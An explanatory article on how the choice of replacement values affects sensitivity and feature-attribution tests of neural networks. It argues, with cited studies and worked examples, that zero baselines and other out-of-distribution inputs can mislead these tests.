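# Choosing realistic input perturbations when measuring a neural network's sensitivity, and why setting inputs to zero misleads

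## What a sensitivity test measures

A sensitivity test shows which inputs a neural network responds to. The tester changes part of an input, runs the network again and compares the new output with the old one. Developers use these tests to look for errors in a model, to drop inputs that contribute nothing, and to explain individual predictions in fields such as medicine. The result depends heavily on the new values the tester chooses, and some choices are better than others.

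A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns an output, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. Training adjusts the network's weights until f gives good outputs on a set of examples. The function also returns outputs for inputs that resemble none of those examples, but training did little to make these outputs, called extrapolations, meaningful.

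A feature is a single input or a group of inputs that belong together, such as a sensor reading, a table column, an image region, or a word. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more features, which turns the input x into x′. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes in a stated way, so the test compares the output f(x) with f(x′).

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, trained a small network on an open dataset of diabetes patients. The network takes eight inputs (number of pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin, body mass index, a score for family history, and age) and has ten hidden units and one output between 0 and 1. It classified 82.5% of the 200 test patients correctly. The first patient in the dataset is 50 years old, with six pregnancies, a glucose reading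 of 148 and a body mass index of 33.6.

### Small changes and removals

People run sensitivity tests to settle two different questions, and they often confuse them. One is how the output responds to a small change. If this patient's glucose had come out at 150 instead of 148, how far would the predicted probability move? There are three usual measures:

- The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at the point x.
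- The finite difference, [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h, approximates that slope with an actual step of size h in feature i alone (eᵢ is 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere).
- The output spread under noise is the standard deviation of f(x + ε), where ε is random noise on some or all of the features. For small independent errors of typical size σᵢ it is roughly √(Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² σᵢ²), so a steep slope matters little if the reading is very precise.

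The other question is how much the prediction depends on having the feature at all. Here the measure is a removal effect:

removal effect of feature i = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ, r)

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the other features, left as they are, and r is the replacement value, which the literature often calls a baseline.

A feature's slope and the effect of removing it can rank features in opposite orders, even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a formula for capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But removing the first investment lowers C by 105,000 dollars, while removing the second lowers it by 10,000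 (the paper misprints this as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its total of 115,000), so most of the existing capital came from the first.

In a network the gap can be wider, because the slope changes from place to place. The diabetes network ends in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one feature alone pushes z to 8. The output is then 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003, so a small change in the feature barely affects the output. Removing the feature lowers z to 0 and the output to 0.5. The gradient would therefore make the feature look irrelevant, even though the whole prediction depends on it.

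Ancona and colleagues also show that, for a replacement value of zero, the removal effect equals xᵢ times the average slope between zero and xᵢ, with the other features held fixed. For any other replacement value r, the multiplier is (xᵢ − r) and the average is taken between r and xᵢ. A removal effect therefore depends on the network's slope across that whole range, and part of the range may lie where the network had no training data.

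*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution using a regression with several known linear effects. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, a variant that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, both gave each linear feature a score of about one. That score is the correct slope, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to a single prediction, because the contribution grows with the feature's value while the score stays the same.

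Gradients remain popular partly because they take little compute. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that one or a few passes through the network give the gradient for every feature, while perturbing features one by one takes at least one run per feature. Gradients also need no replacement value. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists this as an advantage, but says it is more natural to ask what happens when a feature is switched off, even though "setting the reference values is hard".

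### Why removal means replacement

A standard network needs a value for every input. The first layer of the diabetes network multiplies eight numbers by its weights, so it cannot run on seven. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, described 26 explanation methods in a single framework and found that most of them simulate removing a feature by replacing its value. The exceptions involve extra training. Some methods train a separate network for each subset of features, so the test describes those networks and not f. Others blank out features during training, so that the network learns to treat the placeholder as "missing". If a network has already been trained in the ordinary way, removing a feature means replacing its value. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, make the same point about images, where a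 pixel cannot be deleted and is usually replaced with a black one. Inputs altered this way are often out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, either in a single value or in the combination of values.

The replacement need not be a single number. A tester can draw many replacements R at random and average the results:

removal effect of feature i = f(x) − average of f(x₋ᵢ, R)

The methods differ in how they choose R. It can be a constant, such as zero or the feature's mean. A marginal draw samples R from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the other features. A conditional draw samples R from the feature's distribution given the current values of the other features.

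A tester can replace the patient's age using either a marginal or a conditional draw. For a marginal draw, the tester picks any patient in the table and copies their age. The fourth patient is 21, so the result may be a 21-year-old with six pregnancies. For a conditional draw, the tester copies the age only from patients who also have six pregnancies and similar glucose, body mass index and so on. Nearly all of these patients will be much older than 21.

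Exact matches on seven columns hardly ever exist, so conditional draws need an approximation. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) finds the k training records nearest to the patient, measuring distance on the kept features only, and takes the removed feature's values from those records. This works well when the table has enough similar patients, but less well for unusual patients, whose nearest neighbours may be far away.

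In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction (its attribution), Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that marginal and conditional replacement agree only when the features are independent. Otherwise they can disagree completely. If a table records body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a network uses only the Celsius column, marginal draws for Celsius change the output a great deal, while conditional draws leave it unchanged because the Fahrenheit value determines the Celsius value. Both results are correct. The marginal draw measures how strongly the network uses the column, but it does this using patients with two contradictory temperatures. The conditional draw measures what the column adds to the information in the other columns.

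Covert and colleagues list the main options for replacing several removed features at once. KernelSHAP, a popular attribution method, draws all the removed features together from their joint distribution, which keeps them consistent with each other but not with the features that stay. Quantitative Input Influence draws each removed feature separately, which also breaks the links among the removed features. A third option draws each feature uniformly between its lowest and highest values, so it also ignores which values are common.

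### Three properties of a replacement

People often use "realistic" for three different properties of a perturbed input. The first is that each value is in range, meaning that it occurs in the data for that feature. The second is that the combination of all feature values is on-distribution, meaning that it is likely to occur under the process that produced the training data. The third is that the input is a plausible variant of the particular case being tested.

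Each value for the 21-year-old with six pregnancies is in range, but the combination is off-distribution. Replacing the first patient's whole record with the fourth's (age 21, one pregnancy, glucose 89) avoids that problem because the new values all come from one real person. However, the change in output only shows that the network distinguishes between two different patients, as expected. It doesn't show how the output would change if one of the first patient's readings were slightly different.

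| What the tester puts in | Each value in range | Combination on-distribution | Plausible variant of this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Only if zero occurs in the data | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Marginal draw | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Conditional draw | Yes | Yes, if the approximation is good | Not guaranteed |
| Another patient's whole record | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reading shifted within its measurement error | Nearly always | Usually, if related readings shift together | Yes |

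Which of these properties matter depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether a slightly inaccurate glucose meter could flip the diagnosis needs plausible variants of this patient. A conditional draw would be too loose, since people with otherwise similar records can have quite different glucose levels. Removing a feature, however, is meant to discard what is known about it, so an on-distribution combination is normally enough. Researchers should test whether a given set of replacements is on-distribution rather than assume it.

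### The older field of sensitivity analysis

Engineers and environmental scientists perturbed models long before anyone perturbed neural networks. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) trace sensitivity analysis to the statistical design of experiments and date its growth to the 1970s and 1980s, when computing power became available. They argue that methods for interpreting machine-learning models are a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers have reinvented some of its tools without crediting the earlier work.

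The simplest of those tools changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed, so any difference in the output has an obvious cause. But it covers little of the input space. If testers move along the axes from a central point, the region enclosed by the points they test makes up a sixth of the space with three inputs and less than 1% with five. The method also misses interactions, where two inputs matter only in combination.

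Variance-based methods vary all the inputs together and divide up the resulting variation in the output. The first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is the share of the output's variance that one input explains alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f(X) | Xᵢ]) / Var(f(X))

A second version, the total index, adds the input's share in every interaction. Miao and Matveev computed both for the diabetes network with 65,536 sample points, and glucose, body mass index and age ranked highest. They then retrained the network on those three features plus insulin and got about 80% accuracy, against about 69% with the other four. This is decent evidence that the ranking identified informative features, but weaker evidence about the original network, because retraining produced new networks.

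The number of runs required limits the method. A standard estimate of the first-order and total indices takes N(d + 2) runs for N sample points and d inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so even 1,000 sample points would require about three million runs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reduces the number of inputs by using masks to treat whole image regions as inputs, though someone must still decide what values the masked pixels take. Miao and Matveev instead tested VGG-16, an image classifier, by adding a small amount to one pixel in one colour channel and recording how the overall size of each block's output changed. The three colour channels gave clearly different maps in the first block and similar ones by the fourth. Their measure is the difference between two overall sizes, so it would miss a change that rearranged the activations without altering their overall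 size.

A more basic difficulty in applying these methods to networks is that the usual Sobol estimate draws every input independently. That is reasonable for a simulator built from physical laws, which should hold for any sensible setting, but a network is fitted only to its training data. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that when features depend on one another, large parts of the input space contain little or no data, and that predictions there "do not reflect any underlying data-generating process". They suggest computing slopes and one-at-a-time effects only where the training data are dense.

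In sensitivity analysis, "local" means at one point in the input space and "global" means across all of it. Ancona and colleagues instead use "local" for responses to tiny changes and "global" for the effects of removing features, even though both are measured at a single input.

### What the software does by default

Many people encounter these choices only as a default setting. Captum is a widely used library for explaining models built in PyTorch, a standard neural network framework. Its ablation tool replaces each feature with a baseline and returns the difference in output, treating each number as its own feature unless the user groups them. Captum's *Feature Ablation* page states that the baseline is zero if the user doesn't supply one. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* also lists zero as the usual choice for occlusion (which slides a patch across an image) and for Shapley values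 (which average a feature's effect over many orders of adding features). The same table includes a permutation tool that shuffles a feature's values among the examples in a batch, which amounts to drawing from the feature's marginal distribution.

The library's developers, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), wrote in *Captum* that the quality of these methods depends on the baseline and that the user must choose it carefully. But the default of zero is easy to leave in place because it raises no error, and it can make the network extrapolate.

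Captum also has a function with "sensitivity" in its name, but it measures how much an explanation changes, not how much the output does. By default, it adds random noise of up to 0.02 in either direction to every input, whatever the units. On raw patient data, that noise would barely change a glucose reading of 148 but could change a family-history score of 0.627 by about 3%.

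## Why setting inputs to zero misleads

The first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant, the bias. An input of zero adds nothing to this sum, so it resembles a missing value, but training adjusted the bias while the feature had its usual values. If a feature averages 100 and has a weight of 0.02, it usually adds about 2, and the bias may include a −2 to balance it. Setting the feature to zero removes the 2 and leaves the −2. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about black pixels, whose values are zero. Treating them as neutral makes some sense for a very simple model, but it is arbitrary once the model has biases or the tester blackens only part of the image.

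### Zero depends on the units

Suppose a model computes y = 0.5 × T, where T is a temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C the output is 10, and setting the input to zero changes the output by 10. The same model in kelvin is y = 0.5 × (K − 273.15). The input becomes 293.15 K and the output is still 10. But an input of zero now means absolute zero, so the output falls to about −136.6, a change of about 146.6. In Fahrenheit the change would be about 18.9. All three versions make the same prediction for every temperature, so the results differ only because zero is a different temperature on each scale.

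Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the equivalent with a network that recognises handwritten digits. The images, from the standard MNIST dataset, show white digits on a black background, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second version of the network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. If a unit had computed w·x + b, its new bias was b − w·m, where m is the shift, so the unit's total stayed the same. Both versions gave the same output for every image and classified 98.3% of them correctly. But zero stands for white in the second version, so setting a pixel to zero there turns it white instead of black.

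They then ran several attribution methods on both versions. The gradients were identical. Gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, gave different maps because it measures contributions relative to zero. Integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from a replacement input to the real one, also gave different maps when the replacement was all zeros. When the replacement was an all-black image, the maps matched, because black shifts along with the data. But when they shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, the maps no longer matched even with the black image, and the checkerboard showed up in them. A checkerboard is contrived, but subtracting the average training image pixel by pixel, an ordinary preprocessing step, is the same kind of shift.

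Gradient × input assumes a replacement value of zero, which is easy to overlook because the user doesn't choose it. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that people make the same unstated assumption with a linear model when they say that feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the prediction, which is true only if the replacement value is zero.

Mamalakis and colleagues used climate simulations to train a network to estimate the underlying global mean temperature, without natural year-to-year variation, from a map of surface temperatures at 10,512 grid points. For a simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C. They first compared this map with a map of zeros, which represents a planet at 0 °C everywhere and never occurs in the training data. The most important regions in this comparison lay in a broad band between 55° south and 55° north,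 where the tropics and subtropics store heat. They then replaced the zeros with the average map for 1850–1880, for which the network estimated 14.1 °C. The scores now reflected the 1.3 °C of warming between the two maps, and they were high in eastern Asia, the Americas, parts of the oceans and the Himalayas, which had not stood out in the comparison with zero.

The network gave a sensible estimate for the frozen planet, close to 0 °C, probably because the task is nearly linear. The comparison with zero explained why the Earth isn't frozen, which is of little use to someone studying global warming.

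### Training does not fix the output at zero

Other networks extrapolate less sensibly. Suppose a sensor always reads between 90 and 110, and two networks turn its reading x into a score:

f₁(x) = 0.02(x − 100)

f₂(x) = f₁(x) + 0.05·max(0, 60 − x)

The extra term in f₂ is zero whenever x is 60 or more, so the two networks agree on all the training data, and a tester could not tell them apart using further readings from this sensor. For x = 104, both return 0.08. If the tester sets x to zero, f₁ returns −2 and f₂ returns 1. The output changes by −2.08 in the first network and by +0.92 in the second, so the effects differ in direction as well as size. Expressed as removal effects, these changes have the opposite sign, 2.08 and −0.92. If the tester replaces 104 with 96 instead, both outputs change by −0.16.

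Real networks contain many terms like max(0, 60 − x). The most common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training changes a weight according to how much that weight affects the error on the training examples. If a unit outputs zero for every training example, its weights have no effect on the error, so the error does not change them. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, may shrink them, but training never tests whether the unit behaves sensibly at x = 0. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can therefore behave quite differently there.

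Both results are calculated correctly. The second network returns 1 for a reading of zero, and an engineer whose sensor sometimes fails and sends zeros would want to know that. But that output doesn't show how the network uses readings between 90 and 110.

### Standardised inputs

Many developers standardise their data before training by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero stands for the mean. This solves the problem with units, because a temperature has the same standardised value in Celsius, kelvin and Fahrenheit. It also reduces extrapolation when most values lie near the mean. If the sensor's readings average 100, replacing 104 with the mean changes both outputs by −0.08.

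However, the mean can be an impossible value. Suppose 30% of the patients in a table smoke, with smokers coded as 1 and everyone else as 0. After standardisation, smokers have a value of about 1.53 and non-smokers about −0.65. A value of zero corresponds to 0.3 in the original coding, which no patient can have. The training data contain only the two real values, so they don't determine how the network should behave in between.

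A mean that is possible by itself can also contradict the other features. Suppose a patient in a hypertensive crisis has a blood pressure of 210 over 130, and the average upper reading in the table is 125. Replacing the patient's upper reading with the mean gives 125 over 130, which no patient could have, because the upper number is the highest pressure during a heartbeat and the lower number is the lowest.

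The same thing can happen when the tester replaces all the features at once. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of a fluid heated from below. Three numbers describe its state, and three equations say how they change:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

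Over time the state traces a two-lobed butterfly shape. The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. In the original coordinates, setting all the inputs to zero gives the state (0, 0, 0). The system would stay at rest there, but it never visits that state in its normal motion. After standardisation, zero means the average state, and Higgs and colleagues warn that this may not be realisable either.

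The two lobes are mirror images, so x and y both average about zero. If x and y are exactly zero, the first two equations keep them there and the third shrinks z towards zero. The system then settles at (0, 0, 0), unlike the chaotic trajectories in the training data, which keep moving.

Replacing a reading with the mean also has little effect when the reading is already close to average, even if the network depends strongly on that feature in other cases. Higgs and colleagues consider this correct if the question is what makes a case different from the average. A small effect does not show that the network ignores the feature.

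### When the real value is already zero

If the replacement value equals the real value, the input doesn't change and the removal effect is zero, even when the real value is important evidence. For example, a bank's network may approve a loan mainly because the applicant has missed no payments. Setting the number of missed payments to zero leaves the application unchanged, so the test gives no importance to the main reason for the approval. Mamalakis and colleagues describe the same flaw in attribution methods with a built-in zero reference, which give a score of zero to any input that is zero.

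*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in medical data. Manometry measures pressure along the oesophagus during swallowing. In some disorders the normal wave of pressure is absent, so the sign of disease is a region of low values, and replacing that region with zeros hardly changes the recording. Chest X-rays of a collapsed lung can have a similar problem, because part of the evidence is the absence of a normal lung boundary.

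Geiger and colleagues argue that the replacement should be a plausible recording that closely resembles the patient's own but lacks the signs of disease. They used generative models to produce such healthy versions, which gave more faithful attributions on three medical imaging datasets than zeros, blurred images or random noise. The approach depends on the generative model producing an accurate healthy version of the patient's recording. It is also better suited to explaining why the network diagnosed a disease than to testing more generally which inputs the network uses.

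### Missingness bias in images

Setting inputs to zero can also add evidence that wasn't in the original. In most image formats zero means black, so zeroing a region creates a black patch with its own edges and shape.

Other artificial fillers have the same drawback. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an image classifier assigned a probability of 0.44 to a photograph of a ptarmigan, a type of grouse. Replacing the bird with random noise lowered the probability to 0.19, and replacing part of the background instead lowered it to 0.16. The background probably had the larger effect because the noise made the whole picture look strange, not because the background mattered more than the bird. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

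Jain and colleagues measured it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from each image, in random order or starting with the most or least prominent ones, and recorded how the predictions changed. They compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a complete grid of pixels, so they painted the removed squares black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which converts each square into a separate unit called a token and can work with any number of tokens, so they left out the tokens of the removed squares.

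When half of the squares were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. An image covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network seemed to be responding to the pattern of the mask. With only a quarter of the image missing, most of its changed predictions were already unrelated to what was still visible. Predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent squares were blacked out first. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, a systematic error caused by how the tester simulates missing features. Using other fixed or random colours instead of black gave similar results.

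The vision transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. This comparison changes both the type of network and the method of removal, so it can't show which one helped. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested the transformer with black squares. It still had less bias than ResNet-50, and leaving out the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

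The bias also affected explanations. LIME, a popular attribution method, switches off random sets of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the regions that remain. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings for different colours agreed little better than chance. They then removed the highest-ranked regions. This changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than removing random regions did, but it changed the transformer's predictions much faster than random removal.

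One remedy is to train the network on images with missing squares. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the squares blacked out, its predictions became much more stable and LIME's rankings did better than random ones. Black squares were now part of the training data, so they were no longer out-of-distribution. But retraining takes time, and the results apply to the new network, not the original.

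Sridhar and colleagues later found the same bias in a medical classifier. It correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" after they masked irrelevant parts of the scan with zeros, although the tumour was still visible. To save computation, they proposed correcting the network's output instead of retraining the network. The correction replaces z, the list of scores the network gives to the classes, with Wz + b. They chose W and b so that the corrected predictions on masked inputs matched the network's original predictions on the intact inputs as closely as possible. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as well as retraining.

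The success of such a simple correction suggests that much of the bias is a consistent push towards certain classes. However, Sridhar and colleagues measured bias by comparing how often the network predicted each class before and after masking. Those frequencies can match even if many individual predictions are wrong, though the correction also improved accuracy. More seriously, they fitted the correction to restore the original prediction whatever they had masked, even if it was the tumour. The correction could therefore cancel part of the real effect that a removal test is supposed to measure.

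### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a value. The replacement deletes the original information, which is the only effect a removal test is meant to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call "spoofing". The new value may make the network treat the input as a different but ordinary case, or it may contradict the remaining information and put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

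In the sensor example, suppose the tester deletes the reading of 104 by replacing it with the average, 100. Both networks' outputs change by −0.08. Going on from 100 to zero changes the first network's output by another −2.00 and the second's by +1.00, for totals of −2.08 and +0.92. All but −0.08 of each total comes from the false information that the sensor reads zero.

Li and Janson studied activations, the numbers a network passes from one layer to the next. Researchers often replace one component's activations to find out what it does, a procedure known as ablation. Common replacements are zero, the component's mean, and its value on another, randomly chosen input. None of these contains any information about the current input, so they all remove the same amount of information. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from false information it introduces.

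This led to a search for the constant that changes the predictions least. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs a, where the loss measures how far the predictions move from the original ones. The best constant, a*, minimises g. It can't do worse than zero or the mean, since these are constants too. It also can't do worse than random draws, because their loss is an average of g over many values of a, and an average is never lower than the minimum.

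One test of this used GPT-2-small, an early language model, and sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 33.0% of the loss under the mean, 17.7% of the loss under random draws and 11.1% of the loss under zero. For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zero came from false information.

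Li and Janson checked these results against a more careful method, which replaced each component's value with its value from the same sentence with different names. Using the best constant ranked the components in nearly the same order as this method (a rank correlation of 0.91), while using zero matched the order much less closely (0.59).

The best constant can also make a component look less important than it is, because the constant can carry information that all the test sentences share. For example, if every test sentence is about giving something to someone and a component only signals that fact, a constant can supply the same signal, and the component will seem unnecessary. Using the same search to choose a constant for an input might also produce an impossible value, such as 0.3 for a variable that is 1 for smokers and 0 for nonsmokers.

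### Zeroing activations inside a network

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a striking case in two families of image networks. Besides the tokens for regions of the image, these networks have four extra tokens called registers, which they use to store information about the image as a whole. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers' activations in four different ways and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the image from the network's output:

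| Replacement for the registers | Accuracy, DINOv2 with registers | Accuracy, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their average values | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

The nonzero replacements show that these networks need something resembling normal register values, but not the values for the particular image. Zeroing alone would have made the registers seem essential. The evidence is weaker for DINOv3, because the realistic replacements hardly changed its internal representation of the image (similarity to the original was at least 0.998, where 1 means no change), so the replacements may have been close to the original values. In DINOv2, they changed the representation more (similarity was about 0.95), and accuracy still held up.

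Setting an input to zero doesn't always exaggerate the network's sensitivity to it. These networks also have a class token, which collects a summary of the image for the classifier. Replacing the token with zeros lowered accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and so did replacing it with its average. The token holds information about the individual image, and replacing it with any constant removes that information.

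In language models, the choice of replacement value can determine whether researchers find an effect at all. In 2026, an independent researcher examined an internal signal that responds to repeated words in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researcher wanted to know which attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, produced the signal. Setting one head's output to zero cut the signal by 57%, which suggested that this head was responsible, but replacing the output with its mean raised the signal by 7%. For a different signal and another head, both replacements cut the signal by about 30%. The experiment covered one model and one layer and did not include replacements from other texts, so it can't show how often such reversals happen.

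### When zero is acceptable

Zero is a reasonable replacement if the training data contained zeros in the same place and with the same meaning. For example, networks often process sequences in batches of equal length, so developers pad the shorter ones with zeros at the end. A tester can shorten such a sequence by padding more of it. Zeros in the middle would be unrealistic, because the training data had none there.

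Zero may also describe a real absence, as when a customer has made no earlier purchases. The tester then has to change any related features too, since a customer with no purchases can't have spent 500 dollars. Similarly, Yi and colleagues note that MNIST's black background carries no information, whereas ordinary photographs have no such neutral colour, since even a grey pixel means grey. Among activations, a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for many ordinary inputs, so zeroing a single unit is usually less disruptive than zeroing an attention head, whose outputs are hardly ever all zero.

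Some datasets use zero as a code for missing values. Suppose a clinic records insulin as 0 whenever nobody measured it, and a network is trained on many such records. Setting a patient's insulin to zero then produces an input like those in the training data. But if doctors order the insulin test mainly for patients they are worried about, the network may have learned that a missing measurement is a good sign. Setting the input to zero would then compare the patient's reading with not having been tested, which isn't quite the same as knowing nothing about the patient's insulin.

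The missing-value code must have appeared in training, not just be accepted by the software. Sridhar and colleagues found that the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a program that makes predictions with decision trees, made the bias worse on two medical tables. They don't establish the cause, but a model trained with few or no missing values has had little chance to learn how to handle them.

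Developers can also make zero acceptable after training. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes a classifier that distinguishes camels from cows. Painting the sky a uniform colour may change the classifier's prediction even if the sky is irrelevant, because the picture no longer looks natural. The paper's method adjusts the network until filling in irrelevant regions barely changes its output, while keeping its predictions close to those of the original. The filler is then suitable for testing the adjusted network, but the original may rely on different features even if the two make similar predictions on ordinary images.

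## When an input outside the training distribution is the right test

Zeros and black squares often mislead because they produce inputs unlike any the network was trained on. Researchers disagree about whether a perturbed input should always resemble the training data. Some argue that a sensitivity test should reveal what the network computes, so the tester should change each feature independently of the others, even if the result is unrealistic. In practice, they use marginal draws. Others argue that a network's behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant because the network will never receive them, so they use conditional draws.

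### An unused sensor

Suppose two sensors measure the temperature of the same boiler. After standardisation, each reading has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.9. A network returns the first reading, f(x) = x₁, and ignores the second. Both standardised readings are 2, so the output is 2.

Most of the dispute concerns Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here they divide the difference between the current output (2) and the average output (0) among the features. The tester starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time. At each step, the tester keeps the revealed features at their real values, draws the others at random, and averages the output. A feature's Shapley value is the change in this average when the tester reveals that feature, averaged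 over all possible orders.

| Features kept at their real values | Average output, marginal draws | Average output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First sensor | 2 | 2 |
| Second sensor | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only when the tester keeps the second sensor's reading and draws a new one for the first. Marginal draws average 0, while conditional draws average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 because they depend on the second sensor's reading.

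With marginal draws, revealing the first sensor raises the average by 2 in either order, and revealing the second never changes it. The Shapley values are therefore 2 and 0. With conditional draws they are:

first sensor: ½ × [(2 − 0) + (2 − 1.8)] = 1.1

second sensor: ½ × [(1.8 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0.9

The second sensor gets almost half the credit for an output that the network computes without it.

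Conditional draws can also make a feature look less important than it is. Suppose the tester replaces only the first reading and measures the mean squared change in the output. The result is 2 for a marginal draw but 2 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.38 for a conditional draw, because the second reading keeps the replacement close to the real value. If the correlation were 0.99, the conditional result would be only 0.04, although the network would still rely entirely on the first sensor.

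### The case for changing features independently

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to credit a feature that the function doesn't use. In their example, two binary features are always equal and the function returns the first. Conditional draws give each feature half the credit.

Janzing and colleagues blame a confusion between observing a value and setting it. If an engineer observes a high reading on the second sensor, the first reading is probably high too, because the boiler is hot. If the engineer types a high number into the network's second input, the first input doesn't change. A sensitivity test sets values, so they argue that the tester should draw the other inputs from their usual joint distribution, without adjusting them to fit the value that was set.

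This argument requires no knowledge of how the boiler works. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers a program receives. The boiler's temperature affects both sensors, but a tester can change one of the program's inputs without changing the other.

Janzing and colleagues were also defending existing software. The theory behind SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, specified conditional draws, but the software used marginal draws as an easier approximation. They argued that the approximation was actually the right method and wanted to discourage other researchers from "improving" it.

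### The case for realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal draws test a network on inputs outside its training distribution. They add that two networks can behave identically on all real data and still get different explanations. Suppose the two boiler sensors always agreed exactly. A network that returns the first reading and one that returns the second would then give the same output for every real input. With both readings at 2, marginal draws would give Shapley values of 2 and 0 for the first network and 0 and 2 for the second, while conditional draws would give 1 and 1 for both.

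This matters when the feature is sensitive. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but with marginal draws the importance of sex fell to zero. Conditional draws gave similar explanations for both networks. The marginal result is correct if the question is whether the network uses the column. But it is poor evidence that the new network is fair, because other columns contain much of the same information and the predictions hardly changed.

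Frye and colleagues also tested explanations on artificial data with a known answer. Each of 10,000 records had 20 features, all noisy copies of a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. With marginal draws, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at low noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional draws led to far fewer errors.

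They attribute the errors to uncontrolled behaviour outside the data. However, mixing features from different records produces some values near 0 and others near 1, which is a real outlier in this dataset, so the model was probably right to flag it. The marginal draws failed because they compared one outlier with others. Unrealistic replacements can therefore be a bad reference even when the model handles them sensibly.

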